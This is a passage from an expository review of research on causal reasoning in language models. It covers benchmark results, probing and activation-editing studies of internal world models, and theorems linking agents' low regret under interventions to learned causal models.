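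METER's levels are looser than Pearl's. Its lowest level involves finding a cause or effect in the text, and none of the questions requires probabilities. Li and colleagues tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They asked three advanced models about each pair of events without the text and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link.

Every question has five options, so guessing gets 20% right. Without worked examples, accuracy in per cent was:

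| | Finding causes and effects | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The best models nearly match people at finding causes and effects but score about 18 points lower on counterfactual questions. The human figures are approximate because they come from five students who answered questions on 100 texts. Model size hardly matters for finding causes and effects once a model has 4 billion parameters, but it matters a lot for the other questions.

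The wrong options were designed to reveal different mistakes. When models misidentified a cause, they most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the text. For example, a model might blame a crash on the car being on Main Street when the text says the brakes failed. On intervention and counterfactual questions, the most common mistake was choosing a claim with no basis in the text. Such claims accounted for 51% of the counterfactual errors of Gemini 3 Flash, a faster relative of Gemini 3 Pro. In the heart example, saying that the procedure will halve the patient's risk of death would be this kind of mistake, because the text gives no such figure.

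### Which parts of the text influence the answer?

Li and colleagues also looked inside some open models to see which parts of the text affected the answer. They took 500 samples and marked the passages needed to answer each question. They then calculated saliency scores, which estimate how much the flow of information from one part of the prompt to another contributes to the output. These are the average scores in Qwen3-4B for information flowing to the option it chose:

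| | Needed passages, right answers | Needed passages, wrong answers | Other text, right answers | Other text, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding causes and effects | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.126 |
| Intervention | 0.114 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Counterfactual | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.088 |

When Qwen3-4B misidentified a cause or effect, it drew less on the needed passages and more on the rest of the text. On intervention and counterfactual questions, it made less use of the needed passages even when it was right. Li and colleagues think it relied on knowledge from its training instead.

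The scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they measure only the flow between parts of the prompt. The result is also unsurprising. The right answer to a question about causes comes almost directly from the text, so it should connect strongly to the passage it came from. An irrelevant detail should likewise connect strongly to the irrelevant passage. The answer to a counterfactual question doesn't appear in the text, so even a perfect solver might show a weaker connection.

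Li and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they added the needed passages to the prompt as a separate item so that the model no longer had to find them. Accuracy rose by 3 points for finding causes and effects, 2.5 for intervention and 4.6 for counterfactuals. If the main problem were overlooking the evidence, accuracy should have risen much more.

### Do reasoning models make fewer of these mistakes?

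METER provides the best evidence on this question because it includes two versions of Qwen3-Next, one conventional and one trained to reason. The reasoning version scored 0.8 points higher at finding causes and effects, 2.4 points higher on intervention and 6.1 points higher on counterfactuals. With worked examples, it led by 4.5, 8.3 and 7.2 points. Reasoning therefore helps, but the reasoning version still scored only 73.5% on counterfactual questions with worked examples. These gains are modest compared with those on CLadder, where reasoning often lets a model work through arithmetic step by step.

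The other three studies provide much less evidence about reasoning models. Yamin and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and prompting GPT-4o to think step by step is a weak substitute for training a model to do so. The CausalFlip results come from two models with about 3 billion parameters each. On CLEAR-3K, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning version of Phi-4 tied for the best score with Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model five times its size. This may be a sign that reasoning helps, but the two models differ in many other ways.

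None of the four studies tests a model as recent as GPT-5.5. Repeating the narrative tests with such a model would be particularly useful, because it might write out the causal chain as part of its reasoning, which GPT-4o did only when asked.

### Missing ability or too much trust in prior knowledge?

These mistakes could mean that language models cannot reason about causes in ordinary text, or that they can but give too much weight to what they learned in training and too little to the text. The causal parrots argument predicts failures when a text departs from familiar facts, but so does the second explanation.

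The narrative study suggests that the ability is there. GPT-4o could put the events of a backward story in the right causal order, so its wrong answers to direct questions about the same story can't have come from a complete inability to follow it. Prior knowledge of the events doesn't explain these errors, because the researchers chose the events at random. The model apparently relied too much on the usual order of storytelling. In the stories that contradict common sense, it relied too much on real-world facts. But all these stories state their causal links in phrases such as "as a result of", so the ability is fairly basic.

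METER gives more support to the view that models are missing something. Its questions about interventions and counterfactuals require a model to work out a consequence that the text doesn't state. Even the best models fall well short of people on these questions, and showing models the relevant passages closes only a small part of the gap. The many unfounded answers suggest that outside knowledge plays some role, but a model that could work out the right consequence should usually have been able to reject those answers.

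The other two benchmarks don't clearly favour either view. CLEAR-3K has no story for prior knowledge to contradict, and a model may fail because it doesn't know enough biology. The largest models in four of the families tested averaged an MCC of 0.49 on questions for grades 9 and 10 but 0.36 on those for grades 11 and 12, so knowledge of the subject probably matters. In CausalFlip, two very small models did poorly without written reasoning, which is weak evidence about larger ones.

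Replacing the events in METER's texts with invented ones would help show why models get counterfactual questions wrong. If prior knowledge causes most of the errors, they should largely disappear when the model has no knowledge of the events. If the errors remain, the model is failing at the inference itself.

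## Have causal models been found inside neural networks?

A benchmark records only a model's answers, and different mechanisms can produce the same correct answer. Researchers with access to the network can examine its activations instead. They have found something close to a causal model inside small networks trained on artificial data, but the evidence from large general-purpose language models is much weaker.

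### Can a network learn about causes by predicting text?

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token. Pearl has argued that a deep-learning system trained only to predict passively observed data can never get beyond association, the lowest level of the ladder of causation. He compares such systems to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who learn to predict how the shadows on the wall will move without understanding that solid objects cast them (*The Book of Why*, quoted in Butkus, 2025).

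Pearl's argument rests on the fact, illustrated by the drug example, that different causal models can produce the same observations. A system given only those observations could predict them perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between the models.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, accept this but reject Pearl's conclusion about neural networks. A passive learner doesn't choose what it sees, but it may still see the results of other people's interventions, as someone does when reading a report of a clinical trial. Their example is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks to ten inches, and then eats a cake to see how it will change her size. A network might predict such text better if it learned what causes what.

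Zečević and colleagues also think that text contains causal facts. They disagree about whether a network can do more than repeat them.

### Learning 59,049 causal models from text

To find out, Butkus and Kriegeskorte invented a very simple language and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in it. Each text concerns a causal model with four variables, V₁ to V₄, which follow this equation:

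Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summed over all i < j

Uⱼ is noise, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the direct effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. An effect of 0 means there is no arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ. The four constants and six possible effects can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different models.

Each model has a four-letter name, such as ARTQ. Some texts give a model's name, up to two interventions, and values the variables took as a result. Others give the name, one or two observations, up to two interventions, and the correct counterfactual answer for each variable. None of the texts includes the weights.

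Suppose that in one model V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and V₂ turned out to be 0.6. What would V₂ have been if V₁ had been −2? The noise terms U₁ and U₂ have equal variance, so the best guess is that each contributed 0.3. With V₁ at −2 and U₂ still at 0.3, V₂ would have been −1.7. To answer, a solver needs to know how V₁ affects V₂ in this model and how to carry out the three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

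For 1,000 of the models, the transformer never saw a counterfactual answer during training. Its average error on counterfactual questions about these models was still only 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. Its error on the other models was 0.017, so the missing examples made no measurable difference. Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means that at least five in six answers were exactly right.

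The transformer can't have memorised these answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte describe the models' names as arbitrary. If they are, the transformer must have learned the weights of the 1,000 models from the experimental data and combined them with a method of counterfactual inference learned from the other models. This is strong evidence that a network trained by prediction can do more than repeat causal answers from its training text.

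The task was easier than it sounds, however. Arrows always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the transformer never had to work out which of two variables was the cause. With the order fixed and no hidden confounders, ordinary regression could estimate every weight from observations alone. The training text also contained correct counterfactual answers for 58,049 models, whereas real text rarely includes so many worked solutions.

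The result also doesn't contradict the mathematics behind Pearl's argument. In the drug example, two equations fitted the same experiment but gave different counterfactual answers. That can't happen here, because every model is linear with added noise, so anyone who knows the weights can work out the counterfactuals. The experiment shows that learning by prediction doesn't in itself limit a network to association, though what the network can learn still depends on what is in the data.

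### Reading the weights and changing them

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal models' weights inside the network. A transformer processes text in a series of steps called layers, and theirs had 12. For each layer and each weight, they trained a linear decoder, a simple probe that classifies the weight as −1, 0 or 1 from the layer's activations just after the network has read the causal model's name. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

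In the best layer for each weight, accuracy on models outside the decoders' training data was 100% for the constant of V₁, between 65% and 77% for the six arrows, and only 50% for the constant of V₄. Yet the network's answers were almost always right, and it could not have calculated V₄ correctly without V₄'s constant. It must therefore have encoded much of this information elsewhere in the text or in a way that a linear decoder could not read, which is why a decoder's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

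Successful decoding is also limited evidence of what a network computes or uses. If a network only copies two numbers from its input to its activations, a linear probe could read their sum from those activations even though the network never added them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that if a probe can read many different descriptions of the world from the same activations, it can't show which of them the network uses.

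Editing the activations can help settle this. In ARTQ, V₁ has no direct effect on V₂. Butkus and Kriegeskorte gave the network a counterfactual question about ARTQ and adjusted the network's activations until the decoder read that effect as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers then matched the correct answers for a model with an extra arrow from V₁ to V₂. The question stated that V₁ was −0.8 and that an intervention set V₃ to 0.9, so the edit had to change V₂ while leaving V₁ and V₃ unchanged. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to do this.

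Decoding shows that the activations correlate with the weights. Editing changes the activations and shows what happens as a result, so it provides stronger evidence that the network uses what the decoder reads. The two methods correspond to association and intervention, the two lowest levels of the ladder of causation.

The short version of the study shows the edit on only one question. The edit was in the third layer, where the decoder for that weight was right just 40% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the edit may have worked by a different route from the one the decoder was supposed to reveal. The evidence would be more convincing if edits worked on many questions and weights, and if random edits of the same size didn't have the same effect. In the conference paper, Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge.

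### How much of the work does the probe do?

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) developed a way to check whether a probe is solving the problem itself, and tried it on a language model they had trained to write programs for a robot. The robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid, following instructions such as "move", "turn left" and "turn right". Each of the million training texts gave the starting grid, the final grid, and the program that led from one to the other, but none of the grids in between.

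Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position and direction after each instruction, and whether it was facing a rock. But the activations also contain information about the instructions, so a sufficiently powerful probe could have computed the robot's state from those. They therefore trained further probes to read where the robot would have been if "turn right" had meant turning left, "turn left" had meant moving forward, and "move" had meant turning right.

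Running a program is equally hard under either set of meanings. If the probes did all the work, they should have been equally accurate on both tasks. Any advantage for the real meanings must come from the language model, because its training texts followed only those. The results below are for probes with one and two hidden layers:

| | Accuracy with the real meanings | Advantage over the altered meanings |
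|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 instructions | 48% and 51% | 12 and 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 instructions | 52% and 58% | 4 and 7 points |

The training programs had 6 to 10 instructions, so the language model had never seen the grid after fewer or more. The probes were more accurate on the unfamiliar lengths, but the language model contributed less to that accuracy. Accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the model represented the states at those lengths better.

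The language model would have no advantage unless it had encoded something about what the instructions do, which is causal information. The advantage is modest, though, and this experiment does not test whether the model uses the information when it writes a program. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary language, because it requires an alternative world in which the text would have been different, and nobody knows exactly how English writing would read if, for example, smoking didn't cause cancer.

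### A causal graph in the attention weights

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked instead at attention, the mechanism in a transformer that controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It does this with a table of numbers, A, which it computes anew for each text. Each layer usually has several such tables, produced by separate "heads".

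Rohekar and colleagues noticed that attention resembles a linear structural causal model (SCM). If G contains the direct effects of variables on one another, X the variables and U the noise, then:

X = GX + U, and therefore X = (I − G)⁻¹U

The output of attention is Z = AV, where V contains the information that each token supplies. The two equations have the same form, so they propose treating A, after some rescaling, as (I − G)⁻¹. That matrix contains total effects, including those that pass through other variables. For example, if a first move affects a second by 0.5 and the second affects a third by 0.5, the first has a total effect of 0.25 on the third, even with no direct arrow between them. A strong connection in A may therefore not be a direct arrow. To find the arrows, they test which tokens are independent given others, much as the PC algorithm does.

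They applied this method to the last layer of two networks, one that had learned to predict moves in real Othello games and one that had done the same for chess. In Othello, each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In one example, Black's first move turns over a disc, which makes Black's second move possible, and the graph correctly contains an arrow between the two moves.

For a broader test, the researchers gave the networks random sequences of legal moves, unlike the games in the training data, and calculated how clearly each attention table separated dependent tokens from independent ones. In both games, the clearer the causal structure by this measure, the more often the network's next move was legal. In the more detailed Othello tests, raw attention values gave a significant difference between legal and illegal moves at only one sequence length, whereas the full set of independence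 tests did so at every length from 15 to 22 moves.

This correlation may be confounded, because an unfamiliar position could make the attention pattern less clear and also make an illegal move more likely. Rohekar and colleagues addressed part of this problem by switching off heads. The network made more legal moves when they removed the heads with the least clear structure than when they removed those with the clearest. The clearest heads evidently matter, but perhaps only because they carry more information of every kind. The experiment doesn't show that the network uses the particular graph the method extracts.

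The arrows also depend on assumptions. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures associations, the lowest level of the ladder of causation. Their method gets much of its information about direction from the order of the tokens, since a later move can't cause an earlier one.

Some studies also look for causal relations among tokens or events. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, found that transformers trained on artificial sequences learned which tokens are independent given others. They call this "initial evidence" that language models are suited to discovering causal relations. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, extract causal graphs from networks that predict sequences of events. They report beating the strongest rival method by more than 20 F1 points on artificial data and vehicle diagnostic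 logs.

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) reports that transformers trained in the usual way don't learn to base their predictions only on the causally relevant tokens, and that more data and larger networks don't solve the problem. This need not conflict with the other, more encouraging findings. A network could learn most of the right independences and still give irrelevant tokens some influence, which might do little harm until the data change.

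A graph of how tokens influence one another is not a causal model of the world. In a game, the tokens follow the order of the events. But a sentence can mention a death before the poisoning that caused it, and a graph whose arrows always follow word order would then point from the death to the poisoning.

### Good directions and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence against internal world models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The routes were shortest paths in one dataset, approximately shortest paths in another, and random walks in a third.

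A street map is a simple causal model because it determines where each move will take the taxi. By the usual measures, the transformers had learned the map. Nearly all the moves they predicted were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

Legal moves are a weak test, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are tall enough, a program that picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, even though it knows nothing about the board. The researchers therefore used a stricter test, called compression. In this test, a network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection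 on the way to the same destination. A network with a perfect map would score 1.

They also forced the taxis to make random detours. In the table, the last three columns give the share of journeys on which the network's route stayed legal, depending on how often a detour replaced its chosen move:

| Training routes | Compression | No detours | Detours at 10% of moves | Detours at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
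| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Approximately shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not easily explain these flaws, because adding random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a much more accurate map.

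They found a similar problem in an Othello network trained on championship games, apparently the same network that Rohekar and colleagues studied. The network usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. A network trained on artificial games did well, which suggests that varied training games matter more than expert ones.

### The map inside the network

The implied map was wrong, but the network may still have contained a correct one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate representation of Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the activations to tell, at least nine times out of ten, when the taxi was there.

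They also showed that the network used this information. They edited the activations to replace the taxi's actual intersection with one that was a single move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would have reached the destination from the new intersection. Without the edit, it never chose that move, and when they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that move 8% of the time. These comparisons make the result more convincing than the result of the single edit in the short version of Butkus and Kriegeskorte's study.

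Beckmann and colleagues also found the streets represented inside the network. They inserted an intersection into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection became more active. For 76.6% of streets, activity increased the most at the correct intersection.

The network made illegal moves because it represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When a ride has already lasted a long time and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network then outputs a move that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations were very rare in training but much more common in the tests.

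If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signal should help. Doing so raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The remaining errors show that the network still navigates unreliably, but most of the failures seem to come from losing track of its position rather than from a bad internal map.

In the two networks trained on shortest and approximately shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same reliability, and they recovered few of the streets. Vafa and colleagues' probe gave much higher figures for these networks, but it measured average accuracy across journeys, so the results aren't directly comparable. The original conclusion, that the networks gave excellent directions without a good map, still looks right for these two. A map drawn from a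 network's routes, like a causal model inferred from an agent's decisions, can therefore be a poor guide to what is inside.

In a later experiment on physical causes, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law of gravity and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits, as Johannes Kepler did, without learning the forces that explain them.

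Pearl's argument would lead us to expect this kind of failure. The training data included only undisturbed orbits, with no examples of a planet being pushed off course, so the network could predict well without representing forces. However, the test measures how the network adapts to a new task, and Beckmann and colleagues' results show that a network can represent something correctly and still fail to use it.

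In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) call the evidence that language models learn world models "at best mixed", citing the Manhattan study. Mullainathan and Rambachan also worked on both of Vafa's studies, so this judgment isn't independent. It also predates the discovery of the map inside the random-walk network.

### Is there similar evidence for large language models?

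The networks in all these experiments learned from games, routes, orbits or artificial data. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) instead examined ALBERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, though it is old and small by current standards. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, they looked for a situation model, the picture of events that a reader builds from a text and background knowledge.

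One study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word or phrase. In "Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't successful," "he" is Paul. If "successful" is changed to "available," "he" is George. Grammar doesn't determine who "he" is, so the reader has to know how phone calls work.

Yamakoshi and colleagues ran ALBERT on both sentences and swapped its activations at one position in one layer. They measured how much this changed the model's preference between the two names. For example, if Paul was four times as likely as George before the swap and half as likely afterwards, the effect would be 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8.

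In the early layers, the swap mattered most at the word that differed. From the middle layers on, it also had an effect at the pronoun and other positions, including the comma and the phrase "tried to call". A few layers later, it also affected the result at the two names. When grammar alone identified the right person, as in "they weren't" and "he wasn't", information moved more directly from the verb to the pronoun. Swapping activations between sentences with synonyms had no significant effect, so the differences were not just caused by changing a word.

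ALBERT therefore seems to combine the last word with the rest of the situation before it identifies the person. But Yamakoshi and colleagues are unsure whether this amounts to a situation model. ALBERT might be relying on word associations, just as anyone would guess that something tasty is a pie and not a boat, although a further check made this seem unlikely. The main analysis is also limited to pairs in which ALBERT got both sentences right, which were only 31.5% of the total.

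A swap like this transfers everything that differs between the two sentences. It shows where the relevant information travels, but not whether that information includes a causal relation between George being unavailable and Paul failing to reach him. METER's information-flow analysis also traces where information travels, though more indirectly. To test for the causal relation, researchers would need to change only that relation and keep the rest of the situation the same.

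Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, but only through their answers. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles in which the clues determined who sat where. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often accepted different further clues after each. Given the Manhattan map result, these scores can't show what GPT-4 represents internally.

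Matsutani and colleagues looked inside general-purpose models in 2026, but the structure they found was a spatial grid. In the same year, Beckmann and colleagues, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, and Math and Lienhart studied networks trained for a particular purpose. Direct evidence that a network both encodes and uses a causal structure therefore comes only from small networks of this kind.

Larger models might well contain such structures, since they learn from text that describes many interventions. But they are much harder to study, because nobody has a list of the causal relations that a large language model should have learned from its training text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte knew all ten weights they were looking for and could check every edit against an exact answer.

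A test could begin with a problem that supplies its own causal model, such as the drug example. Researchers would look for activations that encode the arrow from severity to treatment and edit them so that the arrow points the other way. If the language model uses a causal graph to answer, the recovery rate it predicts if everyone is given the drug should fall from 0.60 to 0.42. Its answer for patients who actually took the drug should stay at 0.42, because reversing the arrow doesn't change the observed data. The researchers would have to maintain the edit throughout the model's reasoning, or the model could reread the original arrow in the prompt.

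## Can benchmark results show whether a language model has a causal world model?

A benchmark score is evidence for a causal world model only if systems with such a model are more likely to get that score than systems without one. Suppose 90% of systems with a causal world model would pass a test, and 80% of systems without one would too. Someone who gave a system a 50% chance of having a causal world model should raise that to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, after it passes. If only 10% of systems without one would pass, the chance would rise to 90%.

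### What success and failure can mean

Failing a formal test is weak evidence that a language model has no causal knowledge. A good mechanic may be able to work out why a car won't start but not solve a puzzle about six variables called A to F. The students who judged two independent causes of one effect let one cause influence their estimate of the other, but presumably handled everyday causes adequately. Formal questions also require a general method and often arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct usually wrote a correct expression for the quantity in a CLadder question, but in a separate test it got little more than half of the final answers right.

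Passing a formal test is also weak evidence of a causal world model, even apart from the shortcuts that let a random forest do well on CLadder. A CLadder question describes the causal graph and supplies the probabilities, so the correct answer can be computed without knowing anything about alarm clocks, marriages or whatever else the question describes. Some questions use made-up words such as "rixq" and "zuph", whose causal relationship a language model can't have learned in training. A high score can show that the model is able to build a small causal model from a description and calculate with it, but not that it had a causal model of anything before it read the question. Okumura (2026) adds in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that CLadder doesn't test the ability to judge whether evidence supports a causal conclusion at all, which people have to do all the time.

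A model could answer everyday questions correctly by drawing on a large store of separate facts. Suppose it has learned that opening a window in winter cools the room, that a cold room makes the thermostat turn on the radiator, and that radiators often come on after somebody opens a window. It can answer a question about any one of these facts by recalling it. But if somebody has taped a hand warmer to the thermostat, opening the window will no longer turn on the radiator. To work this out, the model has to connect the facts and infer that the window affects the radiator through the thermostat. COPA and the Tübingen pairs contain no questions of this kind.

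Failure on everyday questions is perhaps the hardest result to interpret. When GPT-4o was given a text in which a stressful job leads to euphoria, it answered that the job does not have this effect, possibly because it relied on prior knowledge about stress. A person with a detailed and accurate causal model of working life might also reject the claim. Failing to follow the text is a fault, but it could result from a strong causal model as easily as from the lack of one.

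### What good decisions under many changes imply

Richens and Everitt identify a kind of success that would be much harder to explain without a causal model. In their setup, an agent makes decisions to earn a payoff while somebody changes its environment in many ways. The agent's regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best possible average.

The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. Setting a variable to 1, adding 5 to it, and swapping yes and no are all local interventions. An observer can also mix them, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about such agents:

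1. If an agent makes the best possible decision under every mixture of local interventions, an observer can use its decisions to work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly affect the payoff.
2. If the agent's regret never exceeds some small amount δ, the observer can work out an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing.
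3. In the other direction, a correct causal model is enough to work out the best decisions under these interventions, for any payoff that depends on the same variables. An approximately correct model is enough for low regret.

The first two theorems imply that an agent can't adapt well to all these changes unless it has learned at least an approximate causal model. "Learned" here means that the agent's decisions contain enough information for an observer to reconstruct the model. This definition doesn't specify how the agent stores that information.

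### A bet that reveals the direction of an arrow

Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables. X is "yes" half the time, and Y matches X 90% of the time. These figures would be the same if X caused Y, if Y caused X, or if a hidden variable caused both, so no number of observations of X and Y is enough to determine which is true.

Now somebody sets X to 1 and offers the agent a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if Y is 1. If X causes Y, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9, and the ticket earns 0.2 on average. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, which is still 1 half the time, and the ticket loses 0.2 on average. An agent that wants to make money and buys the ticket is therefore acting as if X causes Y.

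A refusal is less informative because it fits both Y → X and a hidden common cause. The observer can separate these by setting Y to 1 and offering a ticket on X at the same price:

| Causal structure | Ticket on Y after do(X=1) | Ticket on X after do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Buy | Refuse |
| Y causes X | Refuse | Buy |
| A hidden variable causes both | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that buys both tickets is inconsistent. Buying the first makes sense only if X affects Y, and buying the second only if Y affects X. Both can't be true, because a causal graph has no cycles.

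As in the drug example, the observer can infer the exact probability behind a decision from the point at which the agent switches. Suppose the agent refuses the first ticket, and the observer then sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. If the agent buys the ticket for small values of q and stops when q reaches 0.6, its value for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) must be 0.5, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7.

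With more variables, the observer fixes all of them except one, then changes the fixed ones one at a time. A fixed variable is a direct cause of the free one if changing it alters the free one's probabilities. Richens and Everitt recover the whole graph by repeating this for every variable, working backwards from those closest to the payoff. They also tried a version of the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

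The same ticket shows why regret matters. A wrong decision about it costs 0.2 on average. If the agent's regret could be as high as 0.2, it might buy or refuse under any of the three structures, so the observer could learn nothing from its decision. If its regret is at most 0.05 and it buys, the true probability must be at least 0.65, so the observer can rule out 0.5.

Low regret also links the agent's decisions to the real world. An observer who knows only that the agent is trying to win can learn which causal structure the agent assumes, but that structure may be wrong.

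### How far the theorems apply to language models

The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Betting on whether a patient will recover meets this condition, but choosing the patient's treatment does not. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expect the results to extend beyond it. Two follow-up papers, *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), apply the same idea to more general agents.

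The best decision must also depend on how the environment works. If the tickets were free, every agent would take them, so their choices would reveal nothing. Even when the best decision does depend on the environment, the theorems cover only almost all decision problems. The rare exceptions include problems where a variable affects how widely the payoffs vary but not their average.

The result also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that can adapt without being told could also adapt if it were told, by ignoring the information. Any knowledge required for the easier task, in which the agent is told, is therefore also required for the harder one.

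The most demanding condition is low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable. Nobody has shown that a language model meets it in any realistic domain, and the theorems don't imply that more training would produce one that does. If the training data fit both X → Y and Y → X, an agent can't learn which is right, and it will do badly under some interventions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also cautions that ordinary language pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over many steps.

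A language model could also meet the condition trivially. If the prompt states that X causes Y, the language model may place every bet correctly, and the observer will recover a causal model that came from the prompt. The same applies if the language model can run a causal inference program. The theorems would then be true of the whole system, including the prompt and the program, but we could learn little from them about the network.

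### Why behaviour in one setting is not enough

An agent can behave perfectly in one environment without revealing what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has an exact model of how each treatment affects patients, including how their blood pressure relates to their outcomes. They ask what it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

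Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the AI has seen. A good outcome has these probabilities:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will give ordinary patients treatment B whichever model it has learned. With the second drug, it will choose B if it has learned model 1 and A if it has learned model 2. An observer who has watched it treat a million ordinary patients still can't predict which treatment it will choose with the second drug.

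An observer can sometimes rule out a decision in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible. It tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. If nearly all the ordinary patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, the drug would change very little. In the example, only 40% of them did, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

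### What an informative test would need

These results suggest that a benchmark could distinguish a causal model from a store of answers by asking the language model about many interventions in a single domain. CLadder has thousands of questions, but each typically has its own story and probabilities, so a language model never has to show that its answers about one system are consistent with each other.

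The researchers would then check whether all the answers fit one causal graph. Two bets are a weak check, because random choices have a three in four chance of matching a row in the table of tickets. With more variables, random or piecemeal answers are much less likely to fit any graph.

The researchers would also infer the graph from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. A numerical version of the window and thermostat example shows how this would work. Suppose X affects Y and Y affects W, with Y and W each matching their cause 90% of the time. Setting X to 1 makes W equal to 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the new question sets X to 1 and Y to 0 together, the graph predicts that this probability falls to 0.1, because X affects W only through Y. A system that had separately stored that X raises W might give a much higher figure.

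If each of eight yes-or-no variables can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. A causal model needs at most 32 probabilities to cover them all if no variable has more than two direct causes. A language model that correctly answered held-out questions about a random sample of the combinations would be unlikely to have learned each answer separately.

Finally, the prompt must not reveal the causal graph. Researchers could use a familiar domain to test what the language model learned in training, although some of the answers may be in the training text. Or they could invent a domain and let the language model investigate it, to test whether it can build a causal model during the task. That causal model might exist only in the language model's written notes. Neither test would show how the network represents anything. To find that out, researchers would still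 have to examine and edit its activations.

Three benchmarks from 2026 have some of these features. The table compares them with CLadder, which dates from 2023:

| | Causal structure | Evidence | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Stated in the question | Stated probabilities | A yes or no answer |
| CausalDS | Described in a story | A table of data | Estimates, and whether the data can support one |
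| CausaLab | Hidden | Records and chosen interventions | A prediction and the recovered graph |
| ACED-Repair | Hidden | 15 chosen experiments | Whether a repair works, and the explanation |

### Correct predictions from the wrong graph

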